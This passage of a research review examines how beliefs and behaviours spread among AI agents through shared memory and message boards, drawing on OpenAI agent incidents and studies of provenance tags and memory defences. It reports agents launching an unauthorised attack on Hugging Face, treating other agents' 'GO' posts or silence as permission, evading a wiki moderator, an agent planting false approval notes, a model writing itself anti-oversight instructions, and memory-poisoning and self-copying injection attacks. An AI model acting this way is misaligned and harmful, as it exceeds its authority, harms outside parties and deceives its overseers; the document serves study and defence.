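Harmful tendencies spread the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave some violent or harmful answers to ordinary questions, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that small statistical patterns carry the trait and affect only a model with nearly the same weights. The researchers also proved that if a teacher and student start from identical weights, a small enough training step on anything the teacher writes cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait.

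This kind of learning changes a model's weights, which reading a prompt does not. When the researchers only put the numbers in a model's prompt, the preference did not carry over. *Thought Virus* (Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues, 2026) looked for a related effect between agents whose weights stay fixed. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, harmless-looking discussions that contained specially selected tokens biased the participating agents' animal preferences. Someone had to choose those tokens, and a preference for one animal is far from a new goal. The result is evidence that a filter looking for suspicious content could miss some forms of influence, but it is much weaker evidence that a team's values would drift this way by accident.

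A bad value could become harder to remove and spread more easily if a company trains the next version of its agents' model on their shared records. Before that training, an operator can remove the value by deleting the entries that carry it and restarting the agents, but neither step would work if the new model has learned the value in its weights. Every agent running that model would start with the value without reading any entry, so the number of reads and the chance of adoption would no longer limit the spread. Companies would often train a model on text from earlier copies of the same model, so the condition for subliminal learning would often hold.

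Papadopoulos and colleagues mention that agents trained on such records might write more of the same, creating a loop, but they did not test this. If it occurred, checking each entry for bad content would not be enough, since Cloud and colleagues' lists of numbers would pass any such check. If each entry had a provenance tag naming the agent and model version that wrote it, the company could at least leave out everything a drifted agent had written, including entries with nothing visibly wrong.

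## Records of real agent populations

In most studies so far, researchers set up a group of agents to watch something spread through it. Two large records from outside such studies came to light in 2026. OpenAI's agents made a message board for themselves during a test in July, and other OpenAI agents left thousands of posts on a disused German wiki, mostly in June. Both records show agents reading each other's claims during real work. But neither has a control group, so it is hard to tell which beliefs the agents picked up from each other and which they would have reached alone.

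### Twelve hundred agents and a message board

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. In each task, an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. The agents were supposed to work separately. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a shared board by 13 July. About 90% of the agents on the board ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

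The board began late on 8 July, when an agent that had decided its task was impossible asked for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours 76 agents had posted 1,953. Many more joined on 10 and 11 July, when OpenAI launched further batches. This growth can't be used to estimate R because agents came across the board while exploring a service they all used, so the number of newcomers depended heavily on how many agents OpenAI started.

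### Why agreement does not prove contagion

Suppose the payment company's server goes down for a whole morning. Agents A, B and C in the online shop each run the payment test, see it fail, and write "the payment test is broken" in the notes file. The file now has three matching lines, but no agent has influenced another. Agents that run the same model with the same instructions are especially prone to making the same mistake independently.

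Sociologists have a similar problem explaining why friends behave alike, because people tend to befriend others who resemble them, a tendency called homophily. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) showed that observation alone generally cannot separate homophily from influence if some unmeasured trait affects both who becomes friends and how they behave. Such friends will behave alike whether or not they influence each other.

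Homophily was common on the July board. Agents looked for others with the same task and formed teams with their "exact duplicates". OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved, though that set made up only 22% of the test's 898 tasks. Most agents on the board were therefore stuck on the same kind of problem before they read any of its messages.

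A comparison group would help. Let q be the share of agents that reach a belief without reading the board, and p the share of readers that hold it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, the chance that the board converts an agent that would not have reached the belief alone is

a = (p − q)/(1 − q)

If 60% of agents reach the belief alone and 70% of readers hold it, a is 25%. An investigator who attributed every case to the board would put a at 70%, overestimating both a and R by a factor of 2.8.

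Wijk and colleagues could not make this comparison because their analysis covered only agents that had used the board. They also could not rerun the research model without the board, because OpenAI had deactivated the model after the incident. The evidence for transmission therefore has to come from individual cases in which an agent read an entry and then said or did something that can be traced to it.

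### A mistaken belief about grading

Within hours, the agents on the board had answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. But they believed that the grader would also read the full record of each agent's work and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. OpenAI's version of the test did not include this check, although the published version does. Wijk and colleagues think projects based on this mistaken belief made up most of the activity on the board from the evening of 9 July until 11 July, when the agents turned to attacking another company. OpenAI notes that none of this work improved the agents' scores.

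Many agents could have reached the belief without help. Under their instructions, they would fail if they used any other weakness, and some had read the published description of the test. So q, the share that would have held the belief anyway, was probably high.

The board still affected how agents held the belief. The board's founder told a newcomer that the scorer was "STRICT_CAUSAL", and agents described anyone who had seen an unofficial answer as "poisoned". Two agents might easily reach the same conclusion separately, but they would be less likely to choose the same unusual word for it, so the shared vocabulary is better evidence of transmission than the shared belief. Some agents also warned new arrivals not to look at the answers to their own tasks, so a newcomer could learn the belief as a rule before considering how the grading worked.

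The newcomer had the same task as the founder and a much larger budget, so the founder passed its notes on. The newcomer then became the main organiser of the projects. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated parts to others. Of 30 agents randomly chosen by the investigators, nine had received an assignment that could be traced back to the newcomer. The sample is small, so the true share could be from about 17% to 48%. Even 17% would make the newcomer a hub in the sense of the epidemic models, although an agent can carry out an assignment without sharing the belief behind it.

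The belief also changed what agents were willing to risk. Those that considered themselves poisoned thought they had little left to lose, and others recruited them for experiments that might end their run. One recruiter told a reluctant agent that it faced "NO scoring value loss". The agent appears to have given in, although it could have passed its task by submitting the answer already on the board.

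### Predictions that agents could check

Other mistakes on the board did not last as long. The agents' virtual machines sometimes restarted without warning, and an early theory was that they were running short of memory. Agents abandoned it as reports came in of restarts on machines with memory to spare. One agent used very little data to predict when the next wave of restarts would come, and urged a team to prepare for it. The prediction was wrong, and other agents quickly said so.

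Corrections sometimes came too late. One agent saw two large waves of restarts and assumed that a third would follow after a similar interval. It warned others and persuaded some of them to speed up their plans, but no wave came when it had predicted. This is a fairly clear case of transmission, because the agents changed their plans in response to a specific warning from one agent.

The belief about grading was much harder to test. An agent could find out whether its answer was good enough only by submitting it, and it stopped running once it had done so. No successful agent could therefore report on the board that the grader was less strict than the agents thought. Similarly, the belief about the payment test lasted in the shop because agents that skipped the test never saw it pass.

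### Why agents joined the attack

On 11 July, agents on the board began a large-scale attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for information about how the grader worked. About 700 agents took part in total. The investigators looked at 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. Over 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

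The timing is good evidence of transmission. About 20% of the agents on the board were already involved, for instance by looking for login details. After one agent found a method that worked, another reproduced it and posted the result, and hundreds dropped other projects within hours. Agents running the same model might all think of attacking Hugging Face at some point, but agents with different tasks and starting times would be unlikely to do so on the same morning without a common signal.

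Wijk and colleagues had AI agents read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and label each agent's motives, allowing several per agent.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the grader, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
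| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check the labels in detail. If the labels are roughly right, nearly all the agents that joined wanted to know more about the grader, and most did not join out of loyalty to the group or because another agent told them to. For many, this interest in the grader must have come from the mistaken belief that their answers would not pass. An agent that accepted this belief had its own reason to join as soon as it heard about the attack. An operator who looked only for agents copying each other's behaviour would miss this kind of influence.

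Agents often had no clear idea of how the attack would help them. Many wrote in their reasoning that it was outside their task, though the investigators checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts. One agent noted the problem but cited other agents' behaviour as part of its justification for continuing: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four patterns that contributed to the incident. It reports that some agents stopped considering what would help with their own task and began seeking access and information for the group. One agent observed that it had "diverged into swarm/auxiliary". OpenAI gives examples of this change but does not say how many agents it affected.

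### The agents that refused

Some agents read the board and left. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." Another judged what it saw to be malicious and avoided it. A third agent stopped short of restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines but kept using stolen login details.

Neither report gives the number of agents that refused. The figure of over 90% covers only agents that had already been active on the board for four hours, so it leaves out any that looked at the board and soon left. The agents it covers were already used to working together on unauthorised projects, and the rate among all agents that came across the board may have been lower. Agents that left also wrote fewer entries, so a newcomer would mostly have read messages from those that stayed.

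Restraint could also spread through the board. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, but worried that this would be manipulative and asked the others to consent or object. Another agent objected and the first dropped the plan, even though both were probably involved in the attack. One agent posted that it declined to take part because the attack was unethical and unrelated to its task. Later readers could see this post, unlike agent D's silent doubts about the payment test, but the reports do not record whether it changed anyone's mind.

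A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none that did. Some saw no way to reach anyone, and some raised their concerns on the board instead.

### Permission from another agent

The agents increasingly treated each other's messages as authorisation. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but reasoned that it should not harm real infrastructure without permission. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and went ahead, although the second agent had no more right to permit this than the first did.

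One agent also took silence as consent. It announced a risky plan and said it would proceed unless someone objected, but it allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply, and nobody answered in time. Anyone who read the board later would have found a proposal and no objections, and could easily have concluded that the group had agreed.

The agents that wrote these messages believed them, but an agent can also write a false message deliberately. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who follows such incidents, describes a case from a test that the UK AI Security Institute ran in July 2026. An agent that was trying to get malicious code into a public software project left a message for the next AI agent, falsely stating that the code had been approved and was waiting to be merged.

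On 13 July, an agent on the July board confused two names, accidentally posted as another agent, and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents responded by signing messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had written them. By the end of the day, at least 19 agents had posted keys and sent 429 signed messages. But one agent considered verifying a signature and then seems to have acted on the message without doing so.

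### Conventions that agents copied or reinvented

The history of mailboxes on the board shows how investigators can distinguish copying from independent invention. At first, agents posted everything in one long list. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent found the main list too long and came up with the same solution. In its reasoning, it described this as a new convention and did not mention the earlier folder, so Wijk and colleagues believe it had the idea independently.

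About eight hours later, a third mailbox appeared. Within about seven minutes, another agent read the entry, reasoned that it would use "this new convention", and then made its own mailbox. This is the earliest clear case of copying that the investigators found. Counting mailboxes would not distinguish this copy from the second mailbox, but only the copy counts as a hop.

The agents could misread what was happening. Most of those who began to post on the board had seen the founder's messages and learned from them, but the founder concluded that many agents had "simultaneously discovered messaging". This explanation was not absurd, because other agents had started a smaller board a few hours earlier, though the founder did not know about it.

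The investigators also came close to measuring adoption directly. They had an AI model match messages in the transcripts to the agents that wrote and read them, and score from 1 to 5 how much each message changed what the reader did. These are nearly the data needed to estimate R, but the model picked out only the ten most important messages that an agent read in each context window, and left out any that the agent did not respond to in some way. Without the messages that agents read and disregarded, nobody can calculate the chance of adoption per exposure.

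### The board that came back

Agents had already made a board before the July one. OpenAI's technical report traces the practice of leaving notes to 12 May, when an agent in training left one asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Others found such notes the next day and added their own, and these grew into a board. In early July, heavy use by agents brought down the service that held one such board. OpenAI replaced the service on 6 July, which erased all the messages, and the tests resumed the next day. Agents were leaving each other messages again about 20 hours after the first agents in the investigators' records had started.

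No agent could have learned this from the old entries, because they no longer existed. The model more likely acquired the habit in training. According to the technical report, OpenAI had trained the July agents while an earlier board was in use. OpenAI believes the behaviour began when models that had learned to cooperate on some tasks started cooperating on tasks they were meant to do alone. It also found that unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model.

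This resembles the risk a company would run by training a new model on its agents' shared records. But the reports do not show whether reading the earlier board during training made any difference. Training on teamwork alone might have produced the same habit. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate how the behaviour arose because their agreement with OpenAI excluded that question.

When the entries did survive, later agents adopted the customs they found there. Wijk and colleagues saw that after 13 July another group of agents found the main board and began signing messages as the first group had. They did not study this second group, whose activity fell outside the agreed dates, but their observation is still the best sign in the record that a practice could pass from one set of agents to the next through written entries alone.

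### Eighteen thousand posts on a German wiki

In September 2026, researchers led by Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd reported that OpenAI agents had used DSEwiki, a largely inactive German site for programmers, as a meeting place. ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* puts their count at about 18,000 posts. Reuters counted over 15,000 edits, according to the technology site tbreak. Tbreak also says the agents were not meant to write on the public internet.

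The agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. At first they mostly left lists of links. In June they began to address each other, pool answers and share techniques for getting round restrictions. Willison's timeline shows about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June, then none from 22 June, presumably because OpenAI had shut the agents down. A few more edits on another subject appeared at the start of July. If OpenAI did step in, the sudden stop doesn't show whether the activity would have died out by itself.

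The first attempt on a wiki came one day before an agent in training left the first known internal note at OpenAI. The published accounts do not link the two events. If they began independently, their timing would fit a tendency that the models already had, but a few days in May are too little evidence to establish one.

On 19 June, agents noticed that a moderator was deleting their pages in alphabetical order. They made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", and one agent posted a notice telling readers where to look "If this page vanishes". The notice is evidence that agents expected others to read their entries. It also shows that agents could act to preserve an entry, whereas in the models of infection through a reservoir, an entry lasts until it expires or someone deletes it.

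Messages on the July board began with "zz" because the tool that agents used to read the board listed entries in reverse alphabetical order, so the prefix put messages at the top. Wijk and colleagues suggest that the founder may have got the idea from an existing folder called "zzhacked". The wiki also had a "zz" custom, but it served a different purpose. Without the agents' reasoning, an investigator might well have concluded that the agents had brought the custom from the wiki.

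Outside researchers can see only the wiki's posts and edits. A reply is good evidence that its author read something, but an agent that read a page and wrote nothing leaves no visible trace. The totals are also a poor guide to how many agents took part, since a few can produce thousands of edits, as a handful of accounts did in the campaigns on Moltbook. OpenAI could answer such questions from its private records. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the company had said nothing about the episode for weeks.

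### Instructions that a model wrote for itself

OpenAI responded to the reports about the wiki by saying that the industry had no standards for disclosing such incidents. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard* quotes the company as saying it was "past time for us to define standards". Later in September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, along with six reports of unexpected behaviour from the previous six months.

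In one case, which Willison quotes at length, a model in training wrote itself a summary during compaction while adding a feature to a piece of software. It ended the summary with additional instructions telling the reader that it did "not answer to corporations or governments" and should feel no obligation to be subservient. Nobody had planted this text. The model was certain to be exposed to it, because the next context window would contain it.

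The model then went back to work and never mentioned the instructions. OpenAI saw no change in its behaviour, and a later summary omitted the instructions. In the terms used for shared memory, the model wrote an entry and read it without visibly adopting it. Such instructions were extremely rare and appeared in a training run that did not produce the final model. The case shows that a model can plant an instruction without an attacker, but it provides no evidence that such an instruction spreads.

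Whether an unwanted instruction persists might depend on how the system stores its memory. OpenAI says that its model GPT-6 Astra can keep notes across context windows in Codex, the company's coding agent, and can search earlier windows. This avoids losing detail through repeated summaries, but it could also preserve an unwanted instruction that the next summary would have dropped.

The self-copying injections that OpenAI has reported likewise affected only simulated tools. In July 2026, Håkon Måløy demonstrated a similar attack on a real product, Microsoft's Copilot for Word. Hidden instructions in a source document could make Copilot alter the document it was drafting and copy the instructions into it, so that the new document could spread them further. According to Willison, Microsoft had 144 days to respond before publication, and no remedy yet covers this whole class of attack. Måløy's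 demonstration shows that such instructions can spread between documents in widely used software, but it does not record an outbreak.

### What the investigators could see

The evidence on the July board became much better as OpenAI released more of it. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the attack. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. On their third visit they received nearly 1,200, chosen by a simple search for use of the board. The larger set let them find the exact action behind 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages and trace who had given assignments to whom. If they had stopped after the first visit, they would have missed most of the chains of influence.

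Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some agents had altered parts of their own records in small tests. OpenAI set the dates and questions that the investigation covered. It also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, so many passages in the report are paraphrases.

The agents also worked under unusual conditions, with hard or impossible tasks, large budgets and fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products. OpenAI later tested how readily a model would break into infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that ChatGPT's set-up and instructions could reduce this tendency more than a hundredfold. An operator of an ordinary coding team therefore shouldn't expect nine agents in ten to join an attack. Other teams are more likely to resemble these agents in how they handle a belief they can't check.

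The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. These agents made errors, and the investigators took a while to catch some of them. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol was also one of the two models on the board, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

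The investigators noticed that Sol often took the side of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent had used stolen login details to submit malicious code with a harmless description, and Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second Sol agent reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have made it sound too serious, partly because the agent had approval from the board. Like the agents on the board, this reviewer treated permission from other agents as real permission. It may have picked up this idea from the transcripts or reasoned that way without them. To find out, the investigators would have had to give the same case to a copy of Sol that had not read the transcripts.

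## Tests of provenance tags and of checks before sharing

Some agents on the July board signed their messages so that readers could check who had written them. A signature would not have helped agent B in the online shop, because agent A did write the note about the payment test. B needed to know that the note was based on one failed run with a dropped connection, which a provenance tag can record. A team can also check the claim, for example by rerunning the test, before other agents read it.

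### What a tag contains

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) describes a design in which each memory entry records an identifier, its writer (a user, an agent, a tool or an outside source), the time of writing, and digital fingerprints of the source data and of the prompt at that moment. The entry also lists its parents, the earlier entries that influenced it, weighted by the strength of their influence. It has one of four trust levels: trusted, derived from trusted entries, derived from untrusted entries, or external. A cryptographic signature covers all these fields, so nobody can change one unnoticed.

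The tag on the payment note would name agent A as the writer and the log of one failed run as the source. The tag on agent B's line, "known to be broken", would name A's note as the source and list no test run by B. Software that counts reports could then detect that both lines came from the same dropped connection. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) suggests also recording whether an agent introduced a claim, verified it or only reused it.

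A memory system can use the tag to rank entries, so that a claim backed by a test run comes above hearsay. It can refuse some entries, such as web page text in a file that every session loads. Or it can let agents read an entry as information but never as an instruction. AAIF's *Agent memory*, a guide from an industry foundation for agent software, recommends that neither a web page nor an agent's note about it should gain the authority of an approved instruction just because it has been stored for a while. Under that rule, B could learn from A's note that the test had failed, but would not treat "skip it" as an instruction unless the shop's owner had approved it.

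Ouyang and Hou enforce a similar rule in software outside the model. Agents can recall any entry, but the system blocks a sensitive action, such as a bank transfer, if it is based on entries that trace back to an external source.

### An integrity rule from the 1970s

The idea predates AI agents. In 1977, a design study for a secure version of the Multics operating system, meant for the US Defense Department, proposed giving every program and file an integrity level to keep programs from using bad data or code from less reliable ones. Under the strictest rule, a program may read only files at its own level or above, and write only to files at its own level or below. Each step then either keeps information at the same level or lowers it, so information can never flow from a lower level to a higher one, however many programs and files it passes through.

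In the shop, the owner's instructions might have the highest level, the notes file the middle one and web pages the lowest. An agent allowed to write to the notes file then could not read any web pages. This would keep out instructions planted on the web, but also the payment company's online documentation.

A milder rule, the low-water mark, lets a program read anything but lowers its trust level to that of the least trusted thing it has read. An agent that opened a web page could still finish its task but could no longer write to the notes file. According to the 1977 study, the drawback is that a program can lock itself out of files it needs, and only a restart fixes this. That is a smaller problem for agents because they restart often, although a restarted agent also loses what it learned from the page.

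The study's third rule lets programs read anything and keep their level, and relies on each program to check what it reads. Many agent memories work roughly this way, but language models are bad at checking what they read because they receive instructions and data as a single stream of text.

None of these rules would have stopped the payment note. Agents A and B have the same integrity level, and integrity levels don't protect against an honest mistake by an equally trusted agent.

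### Copying, merging and rewording

If software copies A's note from the notes file into a database, it can copy the tag too, so the record of where the note came from is kept. But if a consolidation step merges A's note, B's line and an older line about the network connection into "payment test unreliable, skip it", the new entry's tag names the summariser as the writer and gives the date of the merge. That tag is accurate, but nobody can use it to trace the entry back to the dropped connection.

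*From Lossy to Verified* (2026) offers a remedy in which a merged entry inherits pointers to the sources of everything that went into it. The system would still have to follow B's parent link back to A to avoid counting one source as two.

It must also choose a trust level for the merged entry. The lowest level among the parents is the safe choice, but the 1977 study warned that if files inherit levels this way, everything eventually ends up at the lowest level. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) similarly argues that treating all derived content as untrusted would be safer but could prevent agents from doing much of their useful work.

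When an agent rewords what it has read, the system has to estimate which entries influenced the new one. Ouyang and Hou compare three methods: giving every retrieved entry the same weight, asking a second model, and inspecting the model's attention weights. An "untrusted" label passes down a chain only if every link's weight is above a threshold. In one of their tests, the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each rewording, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. A threshold of 0.3 therefore keeps the label for four steps and loses it at the fifth, even if the content is as harmful as before. A lower threshold would keep the label for longer but also mark more harmless entries as untrusted.

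Checks are especially hard to apply to compaction. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) points out that a memory manager decides item by item what to store, which gives the system a chance to intervene, whereas a summariser has to process the whole context window at once.

Ouyang and Hou tested their design on three kinds of attack, all of which succeeded without a defence. Signatures alone stopped one, and adding parent links stopped all three. Signatures alone failed, for example, when the attacker's text entered memory only through a summary that the agent had written and signed. The attacks followed a script and involved no language model, so these results show only that the mechanism works when the system estimates influence correctly.

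They also ran six banking tasks with a real model. Only one attack succeeded without a defence, so they deliberately made the agent vulnerable. All six attacks then succeeded both without a defence and with signatures alone, but none succeeded with parent links.

### A memory service tested by its makers

In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) tested MemClaw, a commercial service that stores memories for groups of agents. Their test program, ArgusFleet, sends requests to the live service and compares the answers with the expected results. It tests scope (who may read an entry), time (which version is current), provenance (where the entry came from) and propagation (whether it reaches the right agents).

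| Dimension | Test | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provenance | Trace 50 chains of four entries back to their start | All 50 complete, with the correct writers |
| Propagation | Search for a new entry | Found in 117 of 120 attempts inside the group and 0 of 80 outside it |
| Scope | Fetch another group's entry without permission | Allowed at first; refused in all 36 attempts after a repair |
| Time | Replace an entry with one that contradicts it | Worked in all 90 cases where the service accepted both entries |

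The provenance test shows only that the service accurately stores the parent links it is given, because the test program supplied those links itself. The test did not check whether agents would supply correct links, or whether the service keeps the links when it merges entries.

The scope failure was a simple programming fault. The service identified the agent making the request but checked only that the agent belonged to the right customer. The operators fixed this within a day. Searches also leaked in 72 of 164 cases, returning an entry that the searching agent should not have seen. This is hard to reconcile with the 0 of 80 in the propagation test.

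The test of contradictions showed that the service could discard a correction and keep the mistake. A filter rejects new entries that closely resemble old ones, and it runs before the part of the system that handles contradictions. If agent D wrote "the payment test is not broken", the filter could reject this correction as a near-copy of A's note. The filter rejected 206 of 400 entries, but the test's repetitive wording caused some of the rejections, so the rate in ordinary use is unknown. When the service accepted two contradictory entries, the newer one replaced the older one, which helps only if the newer one is right.

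New entries also became searchable after a median of 0.83 seconds, so a check that starts after an entry is in the store will often finish too late to protect the first readers.

Margalit and colleagues built both MemClaw and ArgusFleet, and they acknowledge that their evaluation was not an independent audit. They used a single customer account and did not compare MemClaw with other services, but they published their logs and reported the faults prominently. The failures they report are more convincing than the successes, because a company has little reason to invent faults in its own product.

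### Labels that warn the reader

A tag can also be a warning that the agent reads. In a conference talk, *Trustworthy Context Is Untrusted By Default*, Argha reported a test at Arcade.dev, which makes software for agents. The system placed a notice before stored text, warning that another agent had written it and that it might be out of date. One kind of contamination fell from 88.8% to 33.3%.

These figures come from the talk's abstract, which doesn't name the model, give the number of runs or define contamination. The test may have been very small, since eight out of nine and three out of nine would give almost exactly these percentages, but larger samples could produce them too. If the figures measure adoption, the warning reduced *a* by about 62%, which by itself would stop a spread only if R had been below about 2.7. AAIF called the result "a large improvement and a terrible security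 boundary".

Argha's design also records who wrote each entry and when, and stores fingerprints of the files the entry refers to. If someone later fixed the payment test, the system would detect that the file had changed and could mark A's note as out of date. But in the shop, nothing was wrong with the test, so its file would stay the same and the note would still look current. According to the abstract, the improvement came from the warning alone.

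Other labels have had less effect. When Yu and colleagues marked genuine web pages as official sources, acceptance of false claims fell by only one percentage point. The Arcade.dev figures don't show whether agents began to ignore useful entries, as agents did when Peigné and colleagues tested general warnings.

### Planted entries that look like facts

Another approach is to inspect the text. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) examines how well this works and describes four ways for text to enter an agent's memory: a direct command to remember something, a standing rule to save useful information, compaction, and the conversion of a finished task into a reusable procedure. In the last three, the model decides what to keep, so an attacker doesn't need to give a command. For example, a document might state that staff must re-enter their passwords on a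 certain website to stay connected to the wifi, and an agent might save this as a fact about the office.

The researchers ran 3,240 test cases on OpenClaw and on Hermes, another agent system, using the model GPT-OSS-120B for both. OpenClaw stored the planted content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Stored content influenced a later session 17% of the time in OpenClaw and 65% in Hermes. The overall success rate, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results, was about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Hermes saves information more freely and loads its memory at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the agent decides to search.

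In the cases that involved email, Slack and web browsing, the planted text arrived in a block labelled as external data, and the agent had instructions not to trust it. Agents still stored the text at high rates, which suggests that such labels offer limited protection, but measuring their effect would require running the same cases without labels.

Dash and colleagues also tried four filters for detecting prompt injections. The best, PromptArmor, caught 68% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless texts. It caught 84% of attacks with explicit commands or similar signs, but only 43% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Adapting it to memory attacks did not help. The researchers recommend recording the source of each entry when the agent writes it, so that the system can give less weight to untrusted sources, but they did not test this. They also did not study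 memory stores shared by several users.

### Checking the claim itself

Verification before sharing means testing an entry before other agents can read it. For A's note, the obvious check is to run the payment test again. A second run is informative only if it doesn't share the cause of the first failure. If one run in 20 fails at random, two runs in a row will both fail by chance only once in 400. But if the payment company's server is down all morning, a second run five minutes later will almost certainly fail too. The checker should wait, or test the network connection separately.

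Another option is to look up the source. Anyone who opened the log of A's failed run would see the connection error. This check catches invented and misread sources, but not sources that are themselves wrong. The agent that confirmed that "Project Bindweed" existed had found real articles, but one of them came from the fabricator.

General advice, such as a lesson on how to handle refunds, is harder to verify because no single test can show whether it is correct. In *ExpGuard*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) run the same task twice from the same saved starting point, once with the original lesson and once with neutral text in place of the advice. If the task fails with the original and succeeds with the neutral version, they count the lesson as harmful for that task. They run these comparisons in advance and use the results to train a model that predicts how risky a lesson is whenever an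 agent retrieves it. The system rewrites risky lessons and assesses them again before the agent sees them.

The result depends on how the system judges success. Unless the judge runs the checks that agents skip when they follow an entry, A's note would appear harmless.

Keeping the result of a check also helps. *MemGuard* (2026) stores the verifier's verdict and confidence with each entry and uses them later to rank, merge and retire entries. It outperformed ReasoningBank, a memory system that learns from past successes and failures, in all 16 combinations of model and benchmark. The gains were 5.3 to 7.9 percentage points on the web benchmark WebArena and 2.4 to 3.5 points on command-line and software tasks. Checking entries only once, when they were added, also helped, but less.

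### How many sound entries a check rejects

Even an accurate check can reject more sound entries than wrong ones, because most entries are sound. Suppose agents write 1,000 entries, of which 20 are wrong, and a check rejects 90% of the wrong entries and 5% of the sound ones. It rejects 18 wrong entries and 49 sound ones, so 73% of the entries it rejects are sound. The 2 wrong entries it misses make up 0.2% of the store, compared with 2% without the check.

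Combining checks can improve this, provided that they make their mistakes independently.

| Procedure | Checks run | Wrong entries shared | Sound entries lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No check | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One check | 1,000 | 2 | 49 |
| One check, then a second on rejected entries | 1,067 | 3.8 | 2.5 |
| Majority of three independent checks | 3,000 | 0.6 | 7.1 |
| Majority of three checks that always agree | 3,000 | 2 | 49 |

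A second opinion on the 67 rejected entries seems worthwhile. It adds less than 7% to the number of checks and saves nearly all the sound entries, but it also lets through about two more wrong ones.

A check that stops 90% of wrong entries would lower an R of 3 to 0.3 if the entries it misses spread no more easily than the rest. They may well spread more easily, since a plausible claim is more likely both to pass the check and to convince readers.

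### Votes by copies of one model

The last row of the table shows the risk of having copies of one model vote. Voting can correct random mistakes, but not mistakes that all the copies fail to notice.

Statisticians calculate the effective number of independent votes as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of voters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.5, ten votes are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more copies never raises the total above two. Giving the checkers different evidence would be more useful than adding copies. One could read the log and another run the payment test, without either seeing A's conclusion first.

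*A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested an early defence for agent memory. The agent worked out what each retrieved memory implied for its task, and the system discarded any memory whose reasoning differed from the rest. It stored the rejected reasoning as a lesson about what to avoid. On the hospital-records agent EHRAgent, the attack's success rate at the retrieval stage fell from 100% to about 2% or less. But its end-to-end success rate fell only to between 6% and 36%, depending on the model and search method. Accuracy on harmless hospital tasks dropped in three of four set-ups, in one case from 83% to 71%. The models tested, GPT-4o mini and a small Llama, are now old.

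Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, got around the vote by planting forged records stating that earlier safety checks had succeeded, then adding further forgeries that cited the first ones as precedent. The forgeries became the majority. On the hospital agent, the attack succeeded in every run, with or without A-MemGuard. A-MemGuard reduced the attack's success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent, and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. With about 50 runs for each figure, these reductions could be due to chance.

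The payment note could escape such a vote at every stage. While it is the only entry on the subject, there is nothing to compare it with, and the version of A-MemGuard tested in *MemForm* (2026) skips the vote when there is only one record. Once B has repeated the claim, the two entries match. If D then reported that the test had passed, D's entry would be in the minority.

Parent links would show that B's line adds no new evidence. Deshmukh and Das's *MemShield* likewise goes beyond the wording of entries and searches their attached data for signs that several belong to a coordinated attack.

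### Cost, delay and forged tags

Provenance tags add little delay. Ouyang and Hou's system signs and logs an entry in less than a millisecond. A check that calls a language model or runs a test takes far longer, and A-MemGuard analyses every memory it retrieves for each query. A team can limit this work by checking entries according to how many agents will read them. A line in a file that every session loads is worth testing, but there is less reason to test most entries in a large database, since they may never have a second reader.

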